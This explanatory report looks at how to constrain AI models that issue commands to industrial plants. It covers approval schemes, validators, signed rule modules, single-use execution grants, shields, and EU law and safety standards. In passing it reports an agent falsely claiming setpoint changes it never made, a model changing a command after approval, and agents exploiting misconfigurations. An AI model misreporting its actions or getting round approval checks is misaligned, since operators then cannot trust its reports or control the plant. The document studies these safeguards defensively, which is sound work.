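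The practices include giving an agent only the access its task requires, restricting its network connections to an approved list, and building ways to block or terminate it quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. That warning matters to a plant owner when an approval step depends on software settings. But the practices are meant for containing an agent that works largely unsupervised, and they give little help in deciding which commands need a person's approval.

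### Three forms of human control

"Human in the loop" can describe arrangements that leave a person very different amounts of time.

| | Approval of each command | Approval of a plan | Supervision with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the person decides** | Before every command | Once, before a series of commands | During operation, if they object |
| **If the person does nothing** | No new command reaches the plant | The plan does not start | The command takes effect |
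| **Time available** | Until the present setting becomes unsafe | The same before the start, but none reserved for later steps | Until it is too late to prevent harm |

When an operator must approve each command, the time available to decide depends on what the plant is already doing. At a depth of 1.8 metres and an inflow of 0.1, the tank is steady, and the operator can spend an hour considering the model's request for an inflow of 0.5. If the inflow is already 0.3, the tank will overflow in one minute, even if the request is still awaiting approval.

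Approving a plan takes less of the operator's attention. Suppose the tank is 0.5 metres deep and the model proposes an inflow of 0.5 until the depth reaches 1.5 metres, then 0.2 until it reaches 1.8, then 0.1 to hold it there. The operator makes one decision for a filling that takes five and a half minutes.

The plan can go wrong later even if approving it was sensible. If the outlet becomes blocked during filling, the final inflow of 0.1 no longer holds the level steady, and the tank overflows two minutes after it reaches 1.8 metres. Where AI is changing control logic, CISA and its partners suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to determine when a person steps in. The tank's plan could pause at 1.5 metres, with an inflow of 0.1, until the operator confirmed that water was still leaving.

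With a veto, the command takes effect unless somebody stops it. For an inflow *a* above 0.1 and a depth *s*, the time before the tank overflows is

*T* = (2.0 − *s*) / (*a* − 0.1) minutes.

The operator has to notice the problem, decide what to do and close the valve within *T*. With an inflow of 0.5, *T* is two and a half minutes at a depth of 1.0 metre but only 30 seconds at 1.8 metres. A slow valve leaves less of that time for noticing and deciding.

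A supervisor also needs a way to act, which the instructor in the Arizona dive did not have.

### A model without execution authority

A rule can bar the AI from commanding the plant without putting a person in charge. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for recovering from faults in process plants, a job that still relies heavily on operators. One of the design's principles is that "the LLM never holds execution authority".

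In their design, the model proposes a recovery action *â*, and a separate validator *V* produces a verdict:

*z* = *V*(*x*, *â*, *K*, *M*).

Here *x* is the state of the plant, *K* is a store of knowledge about its equipment, and *M* is a model of how the plant behaves. The system carries out the action only if *z* is "accept". Otherwise the model revises its proposal or a fallback takes over, as in *From Detection to Action*.

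The validator is software, so an action it accepts can reach the plant without a person approving it. This design satisfies the security argument for taking authority away from the model. It addresses the argument about responsibility much less well, because nobody has decided whether that particular action should be taken.

Before the model proposes a command, engineers prepare the fallback and decide what the validator will accept. Vyas and colleagues note that software that extracts plant knowledge from engineering documents still needs human review when the documents are safety-critical. Auditors can later consult a log of each proposal, the information behind it, the verdict and the outcome. According to the tutorial, industrial use requires this log.

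One argument for using a software validator instead of a human approver is speed. Vyas and colleagues estimate that batch processes and other slow supervisory tasks allow tens of seconds for each decision, which is enough for a language model running in a remote data centre. It may not be enough for an operator to read a fault report, consult a piping diagram and assess a plan.

A validator can also catch mistakes that an approver might miss. A new temperature setpoint may look ordinary on the screen but be unreachable because the cooling system is already at full power. A simulation would reveal this, but not the contractor inside the tank unless somebody had entered that fact. For a slow plant, it makes sense to run the validator first and show the operator its result. Vyas and colleagues argue for a design in their tutorial but report no performance figures, so the tutorial does not show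 that the design prevents accidents.

### How well people supervise automation

The joint guidance warns that staff may rely too heavily on AI, lose their manual skills and tire of false alarms. It doesn't measure these effects, but researchers and accident investigators have studied similar problems in older automation.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence. *Does automation bias decision-making?*, a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid missed about 40% of such events, compared with about 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about two-thirds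 of the time, even though the gauges were correct and in view.

The participants were students in a laboratory, so trained operators might do much better. Still, the result is a problem for human approval, because adding a good aid made people worse at catching the cases in which the aid failed. A supervisor has very little reason to stay alert when a language model is right 999 times in 1,000.

Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. That averages one every 2.4 seconds. The operators could hardly have assessed an AI's recovery plan as well, and an AI is most likely to propose such a plan during a serious fault.

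Even a fairly accurate AI can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a plant has 200 machines, of which two will fail next month. A model that flags 90% of failing machines and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones will produce about 12 alarms, 10 of them false. For this reason, CISA and its partners advise owners to compare a system's false alarms with the underlying rate of real faults. Staff who have investigated ten healthy machines may pay too little attention to the next alarm.

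Takeover time is the delay before a person has control again. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured it in a simulator with 26 drivers travelling at 70 miles an hour. When the car asked them to resume control in a situation that was not urgent, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. In the slowest case, the car would have travelled about 800 metres. Drivers would probably respond faster in an emergency, but these drivers only had to take the controls, while a plant operator may also have to diagnose a fault. If the tank will overflow in 30 seconds, a 25-second delay leaves 5 seconds for the diagnosis.

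A language model, unlike a warning light, can give the operator a false account of its own actions. Joo and Kim's agent sometimes reported setpoint changes that it had never made. An operator who relied on such a report when approving the next command would be wrong about the plant's current settings. The approval screen should therefore take its readings and its record of past commands directly from the control system. CERN's proposed assistant would partly meet this need by showing a preview of low-level operations. Explanations from the model are a weaker safeguard, and CISA and its partners call it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for OT.

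Falling back on manual operation, as the guidance advises, works only if somebody on shift can still run the process by hand. The same guidance warns that heavy use of AI erodes this skill, so an owner who relies on manual operation has to schedule regular practice.

### Reserving approval for selected commands

Supporters of human approval can accept most of this evidence and reply that a person need not approve every action. If an AI adjusted a cooling system every five minutes, as Google's did, approving each adjustment would mean 288 approvals a day. Google's operators had found it too much work to apply an earlier version's recommendations by hand.

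Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous and the operator wrongly approves one in ten of those. At 288 proposals a day, about ten dangerous commands would get through each year. If the operator reviewed only the two most consequential proposals each day, at the same error rates, they would wrongly approve a dangerous one about every 14 years. They would probably also be more careful with two decisions than with 288. A gate, a safety filter or an interlock would still have to guard against dangerous commands among the other 286.

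Rare, slow and irreversible actions are well suited to human confirmation. A rare action adds little to the operator's workload, a slow one leaves time to think, and a mistake in an irreversible one is worth some delay to avoid. Deploying a new program to a controller usually meets at least two of these criteria, and the assistant in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* already requires an engineer's confirmation for it. Starting a batch that cannot be stopped halfway would also qualify, but an inflow that the gate limits to one minute would not.

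Operator approval can also allow exceptions to fixed rules. If Joo and Kim's safety layer had referred commands to an operator when it refused them for exceeding the limit on cumulative change, it would have interrupted the operator nine times in 14 runs. The operator could then have raised the limit when the chamber's condition justified it. The chamber responds so slowly that there was plenty of time to ask.

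A person who approves only one emergency plan a year gets little practice at judging them. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills and simulations for incidents involving AI agents, and a plant could use the same method for approvals. Some of the practice plans should contain a mistake, so that the owner learns how often the staff catch it.

Fast, irreversible actions are the hardest case for this view. Their consequences are serious enough to justify asking a person, but a person could not respond in time. So engineers have to decide in advance what the plant should do and build that decision into a fixed rule or an automatic response.

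Commands that reduce a danger should not have to wait for approval. If the level in the tank is at 1.8 metres, 0.5 cubic metres a minute is flowing in, and the model proposes closing the inlet, an approval step could use up the 30 seconds left to act. The exemption has to name particular commands on particular equipment, because closing the cooling water inlet on a reactor that depends on it could cause an accident.

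## How laws, standards and site policies become checks

A gate can compare a sensor reading with a number, or a command's name with a list. Laws and company policies seldom contain rules in that form. A water utility's permit may forbid spills, and its site policy may require staff to operate the plant responsibly. Before a command layer can enforce either rule, someone has to decide what to measure, what the limit is, what the equipment should do at that limit, and who may change the limit.

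### Which rules suit a run-time check

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) sets out a method for making these decisions. It starts from management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which describe how an organisation should govern its use of AI. These standards do not list permitted actions, so a company can comply with them while its AI agent runs without a working check.

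Koch therefore sorts requirements by the place where a company can best enforce them. Some belong in the design, which determines what tools and passwords the agent has at all. Others belong in a check at run time or in a later audit. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default. A requirement suits a run-time check if it meets four conditions:

- The event is visible before the action takes effect.
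- The test has a definite answer.
- The business or plant can tolerate the intervention.
- A later review would come too late.

Koch's worked example is an agent that buys supplies. The rule that it may order only from approved suppliers meets all four conditions, because each order names its supplier and the company keeps a list of approved ones. The rule that the supplier ranking should remain fair has no definite test, so Koch leaves it to the ranking's designers, periodic audits and human reviewers.

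Before scoring a requirement against these conditions, Koch rewrites it as a tuple of seven parts:

*κ* = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, *φ*, *δ*, *ε*, *o*⟩.

Here *a* is whoever acts, *x* is the type of action, *r* is the thing it affects, and *φ* is the condition that must hold. The decision *δ* can be to allow, deny, escalate, rewrite or just log the action. The evidence to keep is *ε*, and the accountable owner is *o*. The form is useful mainly because it makes missing parts easy to spot. For example, a rule without an owner has nobody to update it when the plant changes. Koch has applied the method only to this one invented case, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works in a real organisation.

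### "The tank must not overflow"

This rule meets Koch's four conditions. The level sensor measures the depth before the valve opens, and the depth is either above a threshold or below it. Closing a water inlet for a few minutes does little harm, and a review after a spill can't undo it.

The only number in the rule is the height of the rim, 2.0 metres, and a check that started closing the valve at that level would act too late. Suppose the gate allows an inflow of at most 0.5 cubic metres a minute, the software reads the level every 5 seconds, and the valve takes 10 seconds to close. If the outlet is blocked, the water can rise by 0.125 metres in those 15 seconds. The sensor may also read 0.03 metres too low. A check that acts at a reading of 1.8 metres therefore stops the water at 1.955 metres or lower, which leaves at least 4.5 centimetres for ripples.

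| Part of the rule | For the tank |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Level sensor, read every 5 seconds; a missing reading counts as a breach |
| Limit | 2.0 metres, the height of the rim |
| Margin | 0.2 metres, so the check acts at a reading of 1.8 |
| Action on breach | Close the inlet, alert the operator, and refuse any inflow until the reading falls below 1.7 |
| Who may change it | The site's process safety engineer, with a second signature to raise the limit |
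| Log entry | Time, reading, requested inflow, version of the rule, decision, and the valve's position 10 seconds later |

Koch's tuple has no separate place for the margin because a purchasing agent doesn't need one. An order for 5,001 euros exceeds a 5,000-euro limit as soon as the agent drafts it, and the amount doesn't change afterwards. A limit on water level does need a margin, because the water keeps rising while the valve closes.

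The margin also makes the rule depend on equipment that isn't named in it. If a maintenance crew fits a valve that takes 30 seconds to close, the water could reach 2.12 metres and spill, even though nobody has changed the rule. Change control, the procedure for reviewing and authorising changes, therefore has to cover the valve as well as the limit. A simple way to do this is to store the limit with its calculation and a list of the parts the calculation relies on.

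The log entry records the valve's position because a record of the command alone would not show whether the valve closed. For Koch, a good record lets an outsider establish later which rule was applied, whether the check ran and who was responsible for the decision.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a workplace without such records. A forklift's AI system should brake before a collision, but it fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. Nothing on the vehicle shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, so the driver cannot prove that the system failed.

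### "Operate responsibly"

Suppose the model proposes filling the tank at three in the morning, when electricity is cheap but the pump will wake the neighbours. Whether this is responsible depends on how loud the pump is, how much money it saves and how badly the town needs the water by breakfast, so two competent supervisors could disagree. No sensor measures responsibility, and the rule doesn't specify what the valve should do if the plan is irresponsible. Many such decisions could also wait for a manager to review them the next day without much harm.

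Engineers can extract some testable rules from the policy. One might forbid pumping between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. unless the depth is below 0.5 metres. But a model could satisfy every rule of this kind and still run the pump until its bearings fail. Koch uses the term "policy fidelity" for whether a check preserves the meaning of the original requirement or narrows it to something misleading. Managers may mistake a clean record on the narrow rules for proof that the plant is well run.

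A second language model could judge whether each plan is responsible and refer odd plans to an operator. But an attacker could influence the model through the wording of the plan, so it is less certain than a fixed gate. A policy this broad is better applied through staff training, audits and the approval of important plans.

### Signed rules and verified code

If a program contains both the rules and the code that enforces them, anyone who can edit the program can change the rules. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose separating the two. Engineers write and verify a "rule enforcement module", which sits between the AI and the actuators. The module loads the rules as data, which domain experts draft and a public body approves. For a self-driving car, these might be transport specialists and a traffic authority.

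A change to the rules takes four steps:

1. An official connects a hardware key to an offline computer, which calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the rule file.
2. A chip inside the key signs the hash with a secret number that never leaves the chip. The public body can require several officials to sign.
3. Someone copies the rules and the signature to the machine. The connection need not be secure, because any tampering would make the signature invalid.
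4. The module recalculates the hash and loads the rules only if the signature matches and the version number is right.

A security chip runs the same kind of check on the module and the operating system when the machine starts. When the researchers altered the module or the rule file in tests, the computer did not load it. In the tank example, a water authority could sign the 1.8-metre limit, and then neither the model nor the plant's own programmers could raise it.

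Wang and colleagues also prove that every command reaching the actuators is acceptable, even if the AI is hostile and infinitely intelligent. They assume that the AI can't tamper with the hardware, that nobody can forge a signature, and that a set of rules exists under which every corrected command is acceptable in every state. Like Bhattarai and Vu's theorem, the proof covers enforcement of the rules but not their completeness, which Wang and colleagues say is outside their scope.

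Two of their other claims are too strong. One is that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break the cryptography only by trying every key. But RSA, one of the signature schemes they name, would also fail if someone found a fast way to factor large numbers. A plant that relies on signed rules therefore needs a way to replace its signature scheme.

The sample rules cast doubt on the other claim, that governance experts can write the rules without technical help. One is to "slow down or brake when encountering obstacles", which doesn't define an obstacle or specify how hard to brake. Another limits the steering angle to a maximum that depends on speed. This rule can be tested, but only after someone who understands the vehicle supplies the formula.

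The small experiment had GPT-4o-mini plan routes on ten random grid maps of each size, with ten attempts per map. It succeeded in 90% of attempts on three-by-three maps and 10% on seven-by-seven maps. When the module returned each illegal move to the model for another try, the success rate was 100% at every size. The only rule was to stay on the road, which the map defines completely, and the model had as many tries as it needed. Few plants have rules that are so completely defined, and few can allow unlimited retries.

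### Tying an approval to one command

A signature on the rules doesn't prove that an approval covers a particular command. An operator may approve an inflow of 0.3, and the model may then change it to 0.4 before the command reaches the valve. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this gap in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. They work for Havenlon, a security company in Chengdu, so they have an interest in showing that the gap matters.

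In one design, software first finalizes every detail of the proposed action. It then checks the action against a root policy, which local staff cannot weaken, and an operational policy, which can only add restrictions. The policies also list the evidence an action needs. Evidence that is unknown, missing, expired or contradictory counts as a failure.

If the action passes, the software writes a "release contract" that records the exact action, the versions of both policies, the evidence, the reasoning and a validity period. A separate step then uses this contract to issue an execution grant, which permits that action once. The software checks the conditions again when the command layer uses the grant.

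For example, the operator's grant might allow an inflow of 0.3 for one minute under version 7 of the site's rules and expire at 10:02.

| What happens after approval | Result |
|---|---|
| The model changes the inflow to 0.4 | Refused, because it is a different action |
| An engineer issues version 8 of the rules | Refused, even if version 8 would allow the command |
| The command arrives at 10:03 | Refused, because the grant has expired |
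| The software sends the command twice | The first is carried out and the second refused |
| The operator withdraws approval before the command arrives | Refused, because the grant has been revoked |

The release contract helps determine whether an event may happen, while an audit record describes the event afterwards. The contract can go into the audit file later, but it doesn't prove that anyone used the grant or that the valve moved. Wu and colleagues also say that their design can't establish whether the evidence is true, whether the operator's intention was understood correctly, or whether the AI has another route to the equipment.

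In tests, a small program for bank transfers gave the specified result in all 34 fixed cases and 15 further checks. In each of 100 trials with 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, exactly one request succeeded. This is good evidence that the logic can be programmed, but nobody has tried it on a plant.

Two of the requirements would need to be adapted there. The basic design refuses a grant if any recorded evidence or condition has changed since approval. A tank's depth changes with almost every reading, so a grant that recorded a depth of 1.213 metres would be useless five seconds later. The engineer would have to record a broader condition, such as "depth below 1.5 metres".

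The design also requires the final check, the use of the grant and the physical effect to form one indivisible step. A database can do this for a bank transfer, but a valve takes ten seconds to move and may stick halfway. The practical equivalent is to make the write to the controller indivisible and then read the valve's position. Single-use grants would still help with the lost connections that Penkov and colleagues described on their sputtering machine, because a repeated command could not toggle a valve twice, although someone would have to find out whether the first command had worked.

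### Laws and standards in force

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the European Union's rules on AI in machines and postponed several of them. The table gives the main texts as they stand in December 2026.

| Text | Status | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Law; applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, including safety components in water, gas and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products | The AI system as a whole, including the model |
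| EU Machinery Regulation | Law; applies from 20 January 2027, with additions on AI due by 2 August 2028 | The whole machine, with some direct limits on the command layer |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Technical standards; second editions published in 2010 and 2016 | The whole protective function, from sensor to actuator |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report from 2024, without binding requirements | The model and the protections around it |
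| ASTM F3269 | Technical standard, revised in 2021 | The command layer |
| European and US aviation guidance on AI | Published in 2024 | Mainly the model and how developers build it |

#### When an AI system counts as a safety component

Much of the AI Act's effect on plants and machines depends on its definition of "safety component". The amended definition covers any component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. It excludes AI that serves only efficiency, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

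A model that closes the tank's inlet when the water is high would qualify because of its purpose, but a model that chooses the inflow to save electricity would qualify only if its failure could hurt someone. The tank's owner might argue that a failure couldn't hurt anyone because an interlock would stop the water in time. It is unclear from the definition whether protections outside the model can be considered when judging the effects of its failure. If they can, a good command layer could take the model whose outputs it checks out of the high-risk category.

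For a high-risk system, the AI Act requires risk management, suitable data, documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and adequate accuracy. It lets the developer decide whether to use a command layer to meet these requirements.

#### Machines

The July regulation moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act where those requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that the change doesn't place immediate new obligations on all machinery.

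The Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without the new AI requirements, but it already has some AI rules of its own. A European Parliament summary lists the machines and parts that need an independent assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers may disagree about whether that phrase covers a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

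The European Union's Machinery Regulation comes close to writing an allowed set of commands into law for vehicles and robots that move by themselves. A remote supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine may accept these commands only while the supervisor can see its working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. Its own control system must carry out the safety functions even when the supervisor gives a command. An AI model in the supervisor's role would presumably be limited to the same commands.

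The regulation is less strict about a machine's own AI. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space", which the manufacturer sets.

Remote-controlled machines must also stop automatically if the driver loses control, the machine receives a stop signal, a safety-related part develops a fault, or an expected validation signal doesn't arrive in time. Software can easily test all four conditions. The regulation doesn't set the time limit for the validation signal, so the manufacturer has to work it out from the machine's speed and braking distance.

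According to Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, machines that reach the market from 20 January 2027 will also be legally required to identify the software they need for safe operation and to collect evidence of every intervention in it, including authorised changes. A record of who moved the tank's limit from 1.8 to 1.9 metres would therefore matter even if that person was authorised to change it.

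#### Functional safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety functions, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Both grade a protective function by how rarely it fails when needed. A function at safety integrity level (SIL) 1 reduces risk by a factor of 10 to 100, one at SIL 2 by 100 to 1,000, and one at SIL 3 by 1,000 to 10,000. The grade covers the sensor, the logic and the valve together, so error-free code does not compensate for a valve that sticks.

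IEC 61511 lets a plant claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for protection in its ordinary control system. A gate written as ordinary plant software falls under this limit even if its logic is provably correct. This is reasonable because the computer can still fail or someone can load the wrong settings.

Suppose the tank's owner accepts one spill in 1,000 years. Under the standard, the owner can't assume that an ordinary control loop fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If a conventional loop fails at that rate, the owner needs an interlock that reduces the risk by a factor of about 88, which is SIL 1.

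Suppose an AI model makes ten dangerous requests a year. The gate cuts these by a factor of 10, to one a year, and the interlock has to reduce that by a further factor of 1,000, which is the top of the SIL 2 range. So adding the model can require a better interlock even when a gate checks every command. The owner could instead build the gate to the standard and claim more risk reduction for it.

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 were not written with language models in mind, but IEC 61508's tables of software techniques mark AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. IEC 61511 requires a plant to analyse the effect on safety and obtain authorisation before anyone modifies a safety function, which would cover a change to the tank's interlock.

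ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions, AI that helps engineers develop a safety function, AI that can affect a safety function indirectly, and AI that is separate enough to have no effect on it. An independent interlock could help the owner show that the model setting the inflow is in the last group. TR 5469 gives advice rather than requirements, and ISO and IEC have been working on a specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

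#### Aviation

ASTM F3269 is a standard for run-time assurance, the kind of design that Auto GCAS uses. It constrains the command layer but sets few requirements for how the unverified controller works. A manufacturer can use it to show compliance where the aviation authority accepts it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concentrates on the model. Its 2024 guidance covers data selection, training and subsequent testing for systems that assist or work with a person. In November 2025 it began consulting on more detailed specifications. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes models that are fixed before use from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with uses where a failure would do little harm.

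The AI Act applies to aviation only indirectly. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the Commission must take the act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The July regulation extended that duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation law.

### Regulator, operator or vendor

Ståhl and Romani, both trade union officials, want legislators to guarantee the protections. They argue that a technical standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't provide, and that responsibility belongs to those who design, make and deploy the technology, rather than to workers. They call the wait until August 2028 a limbo. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* takes the milder view that the protection has moved to another law. The Commission is legally required to write the new requirements, but a worker who uses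 an AI-equipped machine in 2027 won't yet be protected by them.

Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. A system meant to prevent collisions still qualifies under the July definition, so they are objecting to further narrowing.

The main weakness of relying on public bodies is that they are slow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management for AI providers. That standard is unlikely to help anyone choose between a limit of 1.8 metres and one of 1.9. A regulator also can't know how quickly the valve on a particular tank closes.

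Vendors know their equipment far better and are best placed to set some limits, such as a pump's maximum speed. They also bear the cost of new rules. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone those provisions to December 2027 so that manufacturers would not have to adapt their processes twice. But a vendor has a commercial reason to describe its AI as a tool for efficiency, and the AI Act lets the provider determine the system's intended purpose. The exception for AI whose failure would endanger people is the main defence against this.

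Of these parties, only the operator knows about site conditions such as a cracked wall or a contractor working inside a tank. But it loses money whenever a limit stops production, and it may not understand the equipment it bought. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England, and the vapour exploded and injured 43 people. British investigators found that the level gauge had stuck and that a separate high-level switch had not worked. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The supplier had not made this clear to the installer or the operator, and nobody had fitted one.

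The root and operational policies in Wu and colleagues' design offer a way to divide the work. If *K* is the root policy and *P* the operational one, the allowed actions satisfy

Allow(*K*, *P*) ⊆ Allow(*K*, ∅),

where ∅ means that the operator has added no rules. In words, the operator can only shrink the allowed set. A regulator and a vendor could put the ban on spills and the pump's maximum speed in *K*, and the operator could add the limit of 1.8 metres in *P*. After finding the crack, the operator could lower that limit at once without asking anyone.

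Wu and colleagues describe an existing system for software agents, Progent, that handles changes similarly. It automatically accepts a change if it can prove that the change only narrows the agent's permissions. Any other change requires separate approval.

At a plant, however, a narrower limit is not always safer. Lowering the tank's maximum depth, for example, could leave a fire brigade short of water. Operators also sometimes need to relax a limit in an emergency. If the root policy prevents this, either its owner must be reachable at any hour or the policy must already include the exception.

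## Can the allowed actions be written down in advance?

A gate or a safety filter protects only against dangers that somebody anticipated. Supporters of fixed rules think a careful team can list the dangers of a particular plant well enough. Those who favour training or human approval doubt this, because the list of things that can go wrong has no obvious end. One equation from physics can replace many thresholds, but an engineer still has to choose which dangers it covers.

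The simplest rules are lists of commands and ranges of values, which apply to one command at a time. Engineers can also write conditions that involve several pieces of equipment at once, rules about the order and timing of events, and rules in ordinary language that a second AI model interprets.

### Two permitted commands and an overheated pump

Suppose a pump draws water from the tank through an outlet valve. The gate permits "start pump", because the town needs water, and "close outlet valve", because maintenance crews need to isolate the pipe. If the pump runs while the valve is closed, the motor's power heats the water trapped inside the pump. With 4 kilowatts going into 10 litres of water, the temperature rises by about 5.7 °C a minute. Water at 20 °C reaches 100 °C in 14 minutes, and the steam can wreck the seals or burst the casing.

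A rule that refuses "start pump" when the valve is closed would leave a gap, because the model could start the pump first and close the valve later. The rule has to describe the dangerous state, whichever command leads to it:

not (pump running and outlet valve closed).

Conditions of this kind can combine any states that the plant's sensors report. Software can check every combination and prove that no permitted one contains a named danger. People still have to name the dangers, and there are many combinations of devices to consider. A plant with 50 devices has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

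Commands that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, describe an agent that writes programs for a physics experiment with lasers and trapped ions (electrically charged atoms or molecules). Their filter checks each device against its own limits. But several channels can drive one laser beam, so the operator has to write a separate limit on their total power. For example, if four channels may each supply 30 milliwatts and the optics can take only 100, all four can pass their own checks while the beam carries 120.

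An allowed action can also be dangerous because of the surroundings. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), AI agents controlled a simulated robot arm and received routine orders made dangerous by the scene, such as turning on a cooker with an empty pot on it or a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. The users meant no harm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe state in 71% to 94% of these cases, with the worst result at its highest reasoning effort, and it never refused or asked for confirmation. The percentages imply only about 17 cases, so each case changes the result by about six points. A gate that permits "turn on the cooker" would also permit it with an empty pot, unless a rule tied the command to a sensor that can detect one.

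### Small steps and rules over time

An action that is harmless by itself can also cause harm when repeated. Suppose each start warms the pump's motor by 15 °C, and the motor cools by 5 °C in the five minutes before the next start. A motor that begins at 40 °C reaches 135 °C on the ninth start, 40 minutes after the first. If its insulation tolerates only 130 °C, the ninth start puts the motor at risk.

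*SABER* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on software projects, measured how often harm came from a sequence of individually plausible actions. The rate ranged from 5.7% to 37.6% across models and averaged 21.0%. These figures do not transfer to plants, because the tasks were all coding and some of the models, such as DeepSeek-R1, are old. The survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) describes the same problem in robots, where individually safe movements can combine into an unsafe path.

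A rule against such harm has to cover a stretch of time, as the hourly and cumulative limits in Joo and Kim's gate do. Temporal logic is a general notation for such rules, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step".

Operators sometimes start a large pump against a closed valve on purpose, to reduce the load on the motor, and open the valve seconds later. The flat ban above forbids this. Let *d* stand for "the pump is running and the valve is closed", and let one step last ten seconds. The rule

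G(*d* → (X¬*d* ∨ XX¬*d* ∨ XXX¬*d*))

means that whenever *d* is true, it must become false at least once in the next three steps. (The symbols →, ¬ and ∨ mean "implies", "not" and "or".) The pump can then run against the closed valve for at most 30 seconds, which warms the water by about 3 °C.

#### Shielding

A shield is a safety filter that software generates from a temporal-logic rule and a rough model of the plant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Whether it is open or closed, 0 to 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

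The software treats the problem as a game. At each step, an imaginary opponent chooses how the water level changes, within the limits of the plant model, and the shield chooses a valve setting. The software then finds every state from which the shield can avoid breaking the rule, whatever the opponent does. The game for this tank has 602 states.

If the valve opens when the tank holds 93 litres, the level can rise by up to 6 litres in three seconds, to 99. From 94 litres it could reach 100, which breaks the rule. The shield therefore stops the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Nobody had to write down that limit. The shield also opens the valve when the level gets too low and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres.

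Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule and forbids an action only if, in the plant model, the action could lead to a violation that no later action could prevent. The shield can either give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacement also works with a model already trained without a shield. Rules can cover the order of actions as well as their effects. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, includes a rule against taking a given action three steps in a row.

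The proof covers only plants that match the model. If a new inlet pipe delivered 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102 and overflow the tank before the valve is allowed to close. The proof would still be valid, because the software that builds the shield counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the shield.

Rules that depend on a long history also make shields large. To enforce "at most four motor starts in any hour" in one-minute steps, the shield has to track which of the last 60 minutes contained a start, and there are about 524,000 patterns with four starts or fewer. A counter that resets every hour is far smaller, but it would allow four starts just before a reset and four more just after, which is enough to overheat the motor.

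### Plain-language rules and a second model

Some risks can be detected from a system's behaviour, while others depend on the meaning or intent behind a model's output. For example, instruments can detect that an aircraft is stalling, and a protective system can respond without any information about why the pilot pulled back on the stick.

Most of the tank's dangers resemble a stall. Too much inflow near the rim causes a spill whether the model made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions, so one rule about the water level covers both. The meaning of an output matters more when the harm comes through a person's actions. If the model sends the operator a message that the outlet valve is open, the danger depends on whether the message is true and what the operator does next, so no numerical range can separate good messages from bad ones.

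Engineers can cover such cases with plain-language rules, such as "never heat an empty vessel" or "report only readings that you have checked", and use a second model to evaluate each command or message against them. These rules can express almost any limit a person can put into words, but they are the hardest to verify because engineers can test the second model only on examples, not on every possible wording and situation.

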